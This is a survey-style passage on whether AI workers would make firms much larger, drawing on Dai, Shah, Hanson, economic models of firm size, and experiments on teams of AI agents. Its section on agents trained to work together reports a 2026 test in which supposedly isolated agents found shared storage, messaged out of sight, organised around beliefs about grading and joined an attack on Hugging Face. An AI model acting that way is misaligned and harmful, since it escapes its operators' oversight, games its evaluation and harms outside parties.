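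Patel doesn't expect agency costs to disappear completely, though. He expects the conflict between owners and management to get worse, because shareholders would know about as much as they do now, while the AI workers would know everything about the company. He said he was only 25% sure that his account was roughly right.

### Information costs

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument "quite compelling" when he summarised it for his newsletter in 2019, but he doubted that conflicting values were the main problem in large companies. When he worked at them, his goals hadn't differed from the company's, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand. Perfectly aligned workers might have the same difficulty, and explaining the whole plan to all of them could be very expensive.

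Dai replied with an arrangement he credited to Hanson, in which a merged company can let each division operate as if it were still independent while the chief executive looks for occasional chances to gain by coordinating them, so nobody has to understand everything. The mill and the bakery, for instance, could carry on as before except that the mill would charge the right price for flour. Later in the exchange, Shah said he was more convinced that agency problems were significantly larger than the others.

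This reply is mostly right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Dai wanted. It explains why information costs needn't make a merged company *worse* than its parts. For the merged company to be much better, its chief executive has to find many chances to coordinate, which takes information. If there are only a few such chances, loyal divisions can merge without much harm but have little reason to.

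Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn used a simulation to see how much honest misunderstanding can weaken a boss's control over a worker. The two exchange orders, questions and reports, each slightly garbled, and the worker never lies or shirks. In eight of the ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds. These collapses depended on the assumption that as the boss's questions get worse, the worker's answers get more than proportionally worse, which the researchers justified with experiments on human memory. When the answers got worse only in proportion to the questions, control varied but never collapsed. AI workers can pass on exact records, so we probably can't learn much about them from this simulation.

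Shah's worry still applies, because an exact copy of a plan doesn't help a worker who can't take it all in. So Patel's forecast of "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" looks too strong. He suggests in a footnote that AI workers might even do better with a narrower communication channel, since having to be brief forces them to work out what matters.

### Competition between divisions

Shah also pointed out that the divisions of one company survive or fail together. If an independent bakery is badly run, a better one can take its customers, but a badly run bakery division can survive on the profits of the other divisions. He guessed that this effect was small. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts for each division and close any that lost more money than it was worth to the others, though he admitted that this worth might be tricky to judge.

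Judging the mill's performance may be trickier than either of them suggested. The gain from merging the mill and the bakery comes from the mill handing over its flour at cost. The mill then makes no profit however good it is, so headquarters can't use its profits to judge how well it is run. Headquarters could look at the mill's costs, but it would need something to compare them with. It could ask other mills for bids, if there were any. Or it could copy the mill's AI staff and have two mills compete using different methods, which would be much harder with human staff.

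Patel suggests something similar, with departments receiving more money and computing power if they perform well, but he doubts that a company can rely on internal tests alone. Planning inside a firm may beat the market in the short run, but he argues that it needs profits and losses as a slower outside check, or the company may get very good at making things nobody wants. This is a decent reason to expect more than one firm, but it gives little support for expecting firms of today's size, because a few giant companies competing for the same customers would provide the check.

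### Antitrust law

Shah expected existing institutions to stop companies from gaining too much power. He said monopolies often want to merge even now, and the law prevents them. Dai understood the law to forbid a merger only if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or "tend to create a monopoly". Technically, neither condition seems to be met when a mill with a monopoly merges with a bakery that also has one. Shah thought the spirit of the law would stop such a merger. Neither claimed to be an expert, and Shah said he would want to ask a lawyer.

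A regulator could raise an objection they didn't discuss, that the merged company might refuse to sell flour to anyone who wanted to open a second bakery. But blocking mergers wouldn't stop Dai's mechanism, because companies can also grow without buying each other. American law doesn't generally punish a company for becoming large by selling better products. A company that could staff a new business with copies of its best workers would have less need to buy an existing one. Legislators would probably have to limit size itself to keep such a company small. Dai expected competition between countries to weaken such limits, but conceded that domestic fear of concentrated power would help preserve them.

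### Shared values and shared mistakes

Copies of an AI that start out identical may not stay that way. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of cooperating AGIs, suggests that members of a group may have conflicting goals. Retraining the group could also be difficult. When a hundred copies produce one result, it is hard to tell which of them deserve the credit. A copy that is still learning a new skill may get in the way of the others, and the group's worse results may teach that copy to stop trying.

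Shulman's remedy was to keep replacing the copies. Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that this could greatly reduce innovation. Copies adapt to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Patel's mega-Sundar depends on someone solving this problem. His best evidence that someone might is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. This at least suggests combining experience will be easier with AI than with emulated brains.

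Hanson argued more generally that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." For example, two friends may badly want to meet in a strange city and still fail if neither has a phone. Dai told Shah that Hanson's remark was the main reason he was still somewhat unsure of his own argument. He had asked Hanson what the other obstacles to coordination were but hadn't received an answer.

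Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 branch managers each estimate next year's demand, and headquarters takes the average. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by a tenth as much as a single manager's estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is typically off by 71% as much. If the managers are exact copies looking at the same data, averaging doesn't help at all. Hadfield and Koh cite as an example the 2010 "Flash Crash", when stock markets lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the crash worse.

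A company could protect itself from correlated errors by employing several different AI models, but its workers might no longer share the same values. Staying small wouldn't necessarily help, because Hadfield and Koh expect different firms to use copies of the same agent. Correlated errors are therefore a fairly weak reason to expect small firms, though they are a good reason to worry about an economy that runs on one model. The worst shared error would be about alignment. If the developers had misjudged their AI's goals, every worker in the company would have the same wrong aim, and Bostrom's loyal parts would serve each other instead of the owner.

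Hanson's best objection to Shulman was about scale, and it applies to Dai as well. Teams share values better than nations do, and Hanson inferred from this that shared values get harder to maintain as groups grow. He also thought that property rights and contracts already provide most of the gains from coordination fairly efficiently. On this view, making values easier to share would make organisations somewhat larger than they are now, but nowhere near the size of a whole civilisation. But his evidence comes mostly from groups whose members couldn't be copied. The trillions of cells in a human body share nearly identical genes, and they cooperate very well except when cancer develops. This makes very large firms conceivable, but whether firms would grow threefold or a thousandfold depends on how much of the inefficiency of large firms comes from conflicting values and how soon economies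 of scale run out. Dai didn't estimate either one.

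## Economic models of firm size with AI workers

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which firms can hire people, run copies of an AI, or do both. It gives a formula that bears on Dai's question about how large firms could get, but the question remains open. Imas, Koh and Legg all work at Google DeepMind, and Koh also wrote *An Economy of AI Agents* with Hadfield.

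In the model, every worker, human or AI, has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, which includes communicating clearly and sharing colleagues' aims, so it covers both the agency costs that Dai emphasised and the information costs that worried Shah. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

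In their worked example, a firm of m workers produces this much per worker:

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its workers. The middle factor is the gain from dividing work more finely. It rises quickly in small firms and levels off at about 5.75. The last factor accounts for the net burden of dealing with more colleagues, and it shrinks as the firm grows if c is below 1.

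A firm is at its best size when these two effects balance. In proportional terms, one more worker adds 1.75/(1+m)² through the division of work and subtracts (1−c)/(1+m) through worse coordination. Setting the two equal gives m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1. L does not appear in this formula, so better task skills do not change the best size of a firm whose mix of workers stays the same.

| Average coordination c | Best size (workers) | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
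|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.75 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Grows without limit |

At exactly 1, a larger firm always does slightly better, but the gains eventually run out. Above 1, the gains continue indefinitely, and Imas and colleagues call an AI in this range "supercooperative". They judge that current AI systems are below this threshold.

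A firm of six workers would need c to rise from 0.75 to 0.91 to triple in size, and to 0.9997 to grow a thousandfold. Raising c increases the best firm size much more than it increases productivity. A rise from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best size 29 times larger but doesn't quite double output per worker. Output per worker also changes very little near the best size. At c = 0.99, the best size is 174 workers, but a firm of 57 gets 99% as much output per worker. Even a small disadvantage of being big, such as closer attention from regulators, could therefore keep firms far below their best size as long as c stays below 1.

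The absolute numbers mean little. Some real companies employ more than a million people, which would be their best size under this formula only if c were above 0.999998. Imas and colleagues admit the formula is a little "ad hoc" and use more general assumptions in the rest of the paper. The threshold still exists under those assumptions, because it depends only on whether output eventually grows faster or slower than the workforce.

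### An economy of fourteen people

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. Both have a coordination of 0.75. The coordinators have a skill of only 1 at each task but a coordination of 0.97.

In the model, a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills at coding and writing, so a low average in either pulls it down. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". An AI could be more competent than the average individual, who scores about 1.7, and still be much less competent than a team of people. This may be one reason AI can do so well on tests without transforming the economy.

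Wages here are multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and anyone who doesn't work in a firm gets 0.25. The coordinators would score lowest on any individual test and would earn 0.70 alone, but they earn 2.41 in a team because they make everyone else more productive. Coders and writers earn 4.15.

Firms sell to two markets. In the deep market, buyers will take almost any quantity without the price falling. In the niche market, the price falls as firms sell more and reaches zero at 200 units. A firm that keeps getting more efficient as it grows still needs customers, so it can become very large only in the deep market.

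Imas and colleagues then add four kinds of AI in turn.

| | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill at each task | 1.7 | 12 | 1.7 | 12 |
| AI coordination | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| AI firms in the deep market | Many, with 7 copies each | Many, with 7 copies each | One giant | One giant |
| Pay of coders and writers | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
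| Pay of coordinators | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People employed, out of 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

Minimal AGI is about as good as the average person in both respects. Human teams still outperform it, but its copies add so much output that the price in the deep market falls by a third, and wages fall with it.

Greater skill, which gets most of the attention in AI, doesn't make firms larger in this model, even when the AI is supercompetent, meaning better than anyone at both tasks. With supercompetent AI, coordinators come to earn more than coders and writers because they can still make a team of AI workers more productive. Supercooperative AI is mediocre at both tasks, but it leads to a single firm taking over the deep market.

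Even with superintelligence, the coders and writers keep their jobs in the niche market because they accept wages low enough to compete. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes an AI only just past the threshold, and that they do not consider what happens to jobs if the AI improves further.

The fall in wages may be less severe than it looks, because the table measures pay against the cost of running an AI, and the price of what firms sell falls too. A coder's wage buys about 14 units of the firm's own product both before AI and with supercompetent AI, while a coordinator's wage goes from buying about 8 units to about 17. Whether people would feel poorer depends on how much they spend on things that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as land.

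### The jump to a giant firm

Above the threshold, a large firm's cost per unit falls as it produces more. A large AI firm can produce ten times as much for about nine times the cost when c is 1.05, and for about four times the cost when c is 1.60. Splitting production between two rivals would therefore cost more than keeping it in one firm. Imas and colleagues prove that as a market grows without limit, each firm's share shrinks towards zero if c for an AI-only firm is below 1, but nearly all output comes from firms about as large as the whole market if c is above 1.

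In a firm that employs both people and AI, growth can lead to more growth if the AI coordinates better than people do. Coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so a growing firm replaces people with AI, which raises its average coordination and makes further growth worthwhile. If the AI has better task skills but coordinates worse, adopting it can make the firm smaller. For example, if the people in a firm have a coordination of 0.78 and an AI with 0.60 takes half the jobs, the average falls to 0.69 and the best size falls from seven workers to between four and five. Firms might therefore shrink for some time before they grow, so small AI-heavy firms today are not evidence against very large ones later.

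The jump is sudden as a function of c, but not necessarily over time. If AI developers halved the gap between c and 1 every year, the best firm size would roughly double every year and c would never reach 1. Firms would still get very large, but rivals and governments would have warning. They would have much less if AI went straight from 0.9 to 1.1. The proof also applies only in the limit as the market grows infinitely large, so the change could be smoother in a real market.

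A more serious doubt is whether a single threshold exists. The model assumes that the relationship between size and output stays the same however much a large firm grows. But a company might gain from growth up to a million agents and lose from it beyond a billion, perhaps because nobody at headquarters can keep track of local conditions. It would then have a best size, though that size might be larger than its market could support.

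After the jump, firms' workforces shrink again, because better coordination lets a firm make the same amount with fewer agents and demand is limited. A firm with a competence of 1 needs about 98,000 agents to make a million units if c is 1.05, but only about 23,000 if c is 1.20. The firm still supplies the whole market, so measuring its power by the size of its workforce would get the trend backwards.

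### Losing jobs within firms and between firms

To study job losses, Imas and colleagues raise the value of what people can get outside a firm from 0.25 to 1, which is also the cost of one AI copy. This makes people less willing to take a pay cut to keep their jobs.

In one case, people and AI work together in the same firm. As the AI's task skill rises from 3 to about 3.3, with its coordination fixed at 0.96, the number of coders and writers falls smoothly from 4.6 to zero. In the other case, human firms compete against AI firms. The AI's skill is fixed at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. Employment doesn't change until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human firms and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

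Which case applies depends on whether firms do better with a mix of people and AI. If people and AI are good at different tasks, a mixed firm does best and replaces its people gradually. If the workers with the better skills also coordinate better, mixed teams do worse, so people and AI end up in separate firms, and one kind of firm can drive the other out of business.

The sudden case happens well below the threshold, and the winning firms have only about eleven AI workers each, so mass job loss in this model doesn't require a giant firm. Wages fall from 1.14 to 1 beforehand, but anyone watching only the unemployment rate would miss this warning. The gradual case could also be quick. A 10% improvement in the AI's skill removed every coder and writer from the mixed firm, and AI developers might achieve that in a few months.

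Improving AI can also raise wages before it lowers them. In another example, it makes firms larger, and larger firms pay more for people who coordinate well, so human coordinators' pay rises at first and falls only as the AI improves further. If firms had stayed the same, their pay would have fallen throughout. Rising pay for managers therefore wouldn't show that their jobs were safe.

### What the model leaves out

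Competition in the model is unusually strong. Firms and workers take prices as given, and every active firm just breaks even. Anyone can propose to replace the whole industry with a different arrangement, and the proposal succeeds if it leaves no worker or customer worse off. A giant firm that overcharged would lose its market to an identical firm with lower prices.

This assumption matters most when it is least plausible. In the example of the mill and the bakery, the merged monopoly charged 6 for bread that cost nothing to make. To challenge a firm with falling costs and a billion AI workers, a competitor would have to enter at almost the same size and persuade the incumbent's customers to switch all at once. If it couldn't, the incumbent would keep much of the gain as profit, so the model is a decent guide to how large firms would become but not to who would benefit.

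The model also leaves out politics, so firms can't lobby and governments can't break them up. It assumes that everyone can rent the same AI at the same price, so no developer can keep its best model for itself. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single giant firm in practice. They say repeatedly that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and that the paper doesn't describe Google's plans. Google is one of the few companies that could plausibly become such a firm, so a model in which giants cannot exploit their customers is convenient for it. But the assumption about entry has a long history in economics, and Imas and colleagues state it openly.

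The large firm in this model also dominates only one market, whereas Dai imagined one firm running the entire economy. That would need economies of scope, meaning savings from doing many different things within one firm. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. Two changes push firms to merge: it gets cheaper to maintain unrelated capabilities in one organisation, and different markets start to need similar capabilities, as they might if one AI could learn many trades. The economy then shifts suddenly from many specialists to a few large firms that operate across very different industries. Together the two models come close to Dai's conclusion, but each relies on a separate assumption about what AI will be good at.

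### If buying gets cheaper too

In both models, AI makes large organisations work better but doesn't make trade between organisations much easier. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) starts from the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of buying from outsiders. Klein and Wieczorek expect AI to lower this cost so much that large firms in some industries break up.

Klein and Wieczorek base their argument on how the cost of connecting software grows. If a hundred pieces of software have to work with one another, engineers may have to maintain 4,950 separate connections. If every piece follows one shared standard, they maintain a hundred. Klein and Wieczorek expect AI agents to connect mostly through shared standards, so that a company could add or replace an outside supplier at little cost. The resulting "headless firm" has an interface that turns a customer's request into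 instructions and a thin layer of standards and rules that passes them to a competitive market of specialised AI agents, which do the work.

The remaining problem is checking that work. For a task with k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as b·k^γ + d·q·k². The first term covers tests of each supplier's own work, and it grows more slowly than k if γ is below 1, which requires that companies can reuse tests. The second term covers checks for consistency between suppliers, and q is the share of suppliers whose work has to be mutually consistent.

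The second part can easily outweigh the first. Set b and d to 1 and γ to 0.5. If no suppliers depend on each other, going from 10 suppliers to 20 raises the cost of checking from 3.2 to 4.5. If a tenth of them do, the same increase raises it from 13 to 44. Klein and Wieczorek say the arrangement fails if q grows in proportion to the number of suppliers. Because q is a share, it can't grow like that for long, but tasks that involve enough suppliers become very expensive to check even if q only stays above zero. They accept that their model doesn't suit bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems, and they expect it to do best where mistakes are easy to reverse.

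A second argument for firms shrinking is that knowledge goes out of date quickly in fields such as medicine, law and software, and an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. But a giant company can spread this cost too, because one internal team can serve a hundred divisions, so the argument applies better to medium-sized firms.

Klein and Wieczorek concede that AI also lowers the cost of managing, which by itself would favour larger firms. But they expect that cost to stay high, because subordinates have their own aims and no central planner can process all the relevant information. They may be right about information even when the workers are AIs, but their point about aims relies on the assumption that AI workers will be as hard to keep loyal as human ones, which Dai denied.

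Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to shrink only in industries where knowledge changes fast, standards are achievable and switching to new record-keeping systems is cheap. Elsewhere, they think firms may consolidate. They also think the companies that supply AI models and computing power may grow very large while their customers split into smaller firms. The two founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have a stake in the prediction too.

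Shahidi and colleagues (2025) call the limit of cheaper buying a "Coasean singularity". In Imas and colleagues' summary, AI agents might eliminate the costs of finding trading partners and making contracts with them. If buying cost nothing while managing still cost something, there would be little reason to have firms. But AI might make both nearly free. Imas and colleagues show that if output rises in proportion to the workforce, splitting firms up or combining them makes no difference to efficiency. Firm size would then depend on something else, such as tax law, access to finance or the owners' ambition.

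### A minimum of human attention

In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026), who works at Microsoft, presents a model in which each worker takes up some share of a manager's time. AI reduces this share, but only down to a floor that might remain however good AI gets, because some decisions still need a person. In his example, AI can draft a newspaper's routine stories, but the editor has to decide whether to run a contested one.

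Each worker takes up a share f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK) of the manager's time, where c₀ is the share without AI, f is the floor, K is the amount of AI and γ is how effective it is (unrelated to Klein and Wieczorek's γ). The manager's span, the number of workers one manager can supervise, is 1 divided by this share, so a floor of 5% caps the span at 20. If c₀ is 30% and γ is 1, the span starts at 3.3 and reaches about 14 when K is 10 and about 19 when K is 100. Without a floor, it would be 337 when K is 100 and would keep rising.

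This limits how many people each manager can supervise (the span), but not the size of the firm. In Farach's model, a company with a million workers needs about 53,000 managers in five layers at a span of 20, compared with about 430,000 in twelve layers at the original span of 3.3. Even with the floor, AI therefore removes many of the handovers that Williamson blamed for loss of control. Farach notes that if firms can hire more managers, the floor adds to their costs but does not strictly limit their size.

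There may still not be enough good managers, since a billion AI workers would need 53 million human ones. A shortage would limit how much AI labour the whole economy could use, but not how much of it one firm could own, because ten firms with a hundred thousand workers each need as many managers as one firm with a million. The need for human managers therefore does little to keep power from concentrating, although it would mean many more people could notice if something was going wrong.

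The floor also affects managers' pay. If more skilled managers get more out of AI, their pay pulls ahead at first, but if everyone faces the same floor, other managers' pay catches up later because nobody's span can exceed 20. This result follows from simplifying assumptions about how firms divide up workers and pay, including a fixed number of managers. The September 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier statement that a floor would leave the main long-run conclusions unchanged.

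Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it. He cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which AI models chose between ways to continue a software or research project. The models chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21% of the time when it would appear only after substantial further work. This suggests that some judgements are much harder for AI than routine work. It doesn't show that people would do better, or that the gap will last. In the same benchmark, giving the AI advice from earlier attempts raised its success rate from 15% to 34%.

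A floor might also exist because the law requires a person to be responsible, or because owners don't trust the AI. Competition would put pressure on both. If a company let its AI make the contested decisions and did no worse, it would save the cost of 53,000 managers.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

| Model | Assumption behind the result | Effect on firms | Observation that would support it |
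|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | AI coordination can pass the threshold, and the benefit stays inside the firm | Giants in large markets | Output per copy keeps rising as a team of identical AI copies grows |
| Klein and Wieczorek | Standards and reusable tests make buying cheaper faster than AI makes managing cheaper | Many firms shrink in some industries | Adding the thousandth supplier costs no more than adding the tenth |
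| Farach | Each worker needs some human attention that AI can't remove | Spans stop growing, but firms need not | Review time per worker stays up after routine work is automated |

The most obvious statistic, the number of employees per firm, can't distinguish between these models, because a company that replaces its staff with AI has fewer employees whether it is becoming a giant or a small specialist. Imas and colleagues suggest counting the AI agents a firm runs as part of its workforce, and tracking what it spends on AI against what it spends on people. It would also help to track the share of a firm's revenue that goes to outside suppliers. If Klein and Wieczorek are right, that share should rise in fast-changing industries, but it should fall if firms are absorbing their suppliers.

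Imas and colleagues propose testing how an AI system's output changes with the number of identical copies, while keeping the computing power per copy fixed. This would show which side of the threshold the system is on, at least for the sizes that someone could afford to test. Most benchmarks test one AI at a time, so they would miss this. Near the threshold, an improvement too small for any existing benchmark to detect could reorganise an industry.

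But even a clear result above 1 wouldn't settle the argument with Klein and Wieczorek, because all the copies would be working for the same owner. If they did well because they communicate quickly and can pass on everything they know, copies working for separate companies might do nearly as well through contracts, and there would be little reason to merge. But if the reason was that they had no motive to mislead each other, the advantage would exist only within a firm, as Dai expected. A better test would give the same job to two teams of identical agents, one with a single owner and one with several owners who each want a larger share of the profit. If the team with several owners did much worse, that would support the case for large firms.

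## Evidence so far on AI, coordination and firm size

Most experiments on AI teamwork compare a team of AI agents working for one owner with a single agent doing the same job. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what it finds. The agents in a team are often copies of one model, with no pay to negotiate or careers to protect. In the early experiments, such copies often didn't work well together, although they should have if conflicting aims cause most coordination costs, as Dai argued.

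### Early teams of AI agents

Imas and colleagues report a widely cited finding from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) that teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. The study covered seven popular systems for running agent teams and more than 200 tasks, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail. Some of these systems imitate a software company, with agents playing the product manager and the programmers. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from the study's records, lists GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama among the models used, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

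The 41–87% failure rate counts every failed task, whatever the cause, and single agents also fail at many tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* attributes about 42% of the failures to badly specified roles and systems, and about 37% to breakdowns between agents, such as lost information and conflicting assumptions. It attributes the rest to poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. If each failure had a single cause, breakdowns between agents would cause failure on roughly 15–32% of tasks.

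These look like honest mistakes, which supports Shah's suspicion that perfectly loyal workers would still struggle to coordinate. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't fix everything, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion to support its approach, which relies on redundancy and consensus among agents.

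Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more careful comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In some teams, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results. In others, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

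| Task | Single agent's success rate | Team with a coordinator | Team with no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents, since one can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Planning in the game Minecraft doesn't divide as naturally. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were available instantly, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Communication between the agents also used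 up computing power that the team needed for reasoning. Teams that combined a coordinator with some direct communication between agents did best at planning, but still did 39% worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams with no communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Across all six kinds of task, the teams with no communication succeeded 37% of the time and single agents 47%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63% against 53%).

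Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all tasks and team designs, but the results differed enormously between tasks. The analysis covers teams of at most four agents. It shows that dividing up work can be a bad idea, but we can infer very little from it about a company with a million AI workers.

Other comparisons also favour the single agent. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment in which researchers gave one agent and several kinds of team the same amount of computing power on multi-step reasoning problems. The single agent was almost always best or tied for best. The researchers' explanation is that every handoff between agents risks losing information, which resembles Williamson's theory of hierarchy. Teams did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the input text, and working in teams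 helped weaker models more than stronger ones.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) tested software-designed teams of AI agents against the much simpler method of asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The simpler method usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost.

Better models may further reduce the need for teams. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set, and *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that teams lose their advantage in accuracy as models improve. Teamwork may still matter, though, because people will give better models harder jobs, and a single agent will fail at many of those.

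### Larger teams

Firm size depends mainly on how output changes as a team grows. Imas and colleagues cite work by Toby Ord (2026) in which output grew roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At these exponents, doubling a team raises output by only 39–60%, rather than the 100% that an exponent of 1 would give. If the pattern held for a thousandfold increase in agents, output would rise between 28 and 110 times, and output per agent would fall to 3–11% of its original level. These returns to team size are well below the threshold at which Imas and colleagues' model predicts giant firms.

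Ord's estimate probably understates the value of large teams, because it doesn't account for speed. A company might pay for a hundred agents to do thirty agents' worth of work if they finished in a day instead of a month. The futurist Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents can solve many problems faster, but that the gains from adding agents diminish very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether.

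Adding agents also gave only about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. But one agent can't reason indefinitely, because it can only work with a limited amount of text at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit is a million tokens (small chunks of text). In a forum comment, Ord guessed that a single agent's returns would worsen beyond this limit, which might make adding agents competitive. He also pointed out that if ten agents each produced 900,000 tokens, none of them could read everything the others had written. AI workers therefore have limited attention, like Coase's managers, though at a much larger scale.

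Some experiments have found a best team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of agents build web applications. The computing work per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, as did the total. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found a best size of 16 in a game where each agent sees part of a national flag and the group must agree on the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* explains that smaller groups lacked evidence, while larger ones split into rival camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses.

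The flag game shows how agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate. No agent gains by misleading another, but agents that have seen different parts of the flag still end up in opposing camps. Hanson had this kind of failure in mind when he said that shared values were compatible with poor coordination. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, the same research found that teams mixing different models did better than teams using a single one.

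Eight and 16 shouldn't be taken as natural limits on the size of AI organisations. Large human companies divide people into small teams and let most of them ignore one another. If eight agents make a good software team, a company could run a thousand such teams, and its size would depend on how well their work fitted together.

### Agents trained to work together

The models in the early experiments had little or no training in teamwork. In June 2025, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared AI systems to cavemen because they worked in isolation. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few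 days.

That is an impressive result, but it doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give the same computing power to one agent, or to 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate, and see how far they got. In an interview that Imas and colleagues cite, Brown himself attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to individual agents getting better at long tasks. He also said agents in training easily end up working independently instead of dividing up the job.

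In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a storage area they could all reach and used it as a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to, and some made sacrifices for the group. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observes that agents became leaders almost entirely because of the information they had found and shared. The agents' coordination was much closer to Shulman's superorganism than anything in the earlier experiments.

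It was also useless to OpenAI as a business. The agents organised themselves around false beliefs about how the test would grade them and neglected their assigned work. Dai's argument depends on agents that both coordinate well and try to do what their operator wants. The attack suggests that agents can learn to coordinate without being aligned in this way. A company whose workers behaved like this would have good reason to keep them in small groups, so poor alignment could limit firm size even after AI systems became good at teamwork.

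In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who has published management research and works closely with agents says he once expected that people would have to organise teams of agents as carefully as they would build a company. He now thinks AI can learn to organise work for itself. One user's experience is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but he is probably right that results from teams with fixed roles and rigid procedures will become outdated.

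On balance, the evidence suggests that today's agent teams fail mostly because they lose information or divide work badly, which supports Shah's view over Dai's. But if training removes these failures, firms could still grow as Dai concluded, even though conflicting values were never the main obstacle for AI.

### Whether firms are growing

Large American companies were increasing their share of corporate assets long before AI could have contributed. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax records to measure market concentration, the share of sales or assets held by the largest firms. The largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by the 2010s. Concentration tended to rise most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology.

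This record makes very large firms more plausible, since a century of cheaper communication didn't break the economy up into small ones. But a further rise in concentration over the next few years would be weak evidence for Dai's argument, because it might just be the old trend continuing. And 1% of American corporations is still tens of thousands of companies, far from one firm running everything.

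Early evidence mostly suggests that AI leads to smaller workforces. In the research that Imas and colleagues summarise, startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. They also have flatter hierarchies and smaller shares of entry-level workers and managers. Software developers who use AI work in smaller groups, and in one field experiment, individuals with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it. Established firms that adopt AI seem to move jobs away from routine roles without reducing total employment.

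This pattern fits both the model by Imas and colleagues and the one by Klein and Wieczorek. The comparison between startups is also weak evidence of AI's effects, because founders who build a company around AI may have wanted a small staff anyway.

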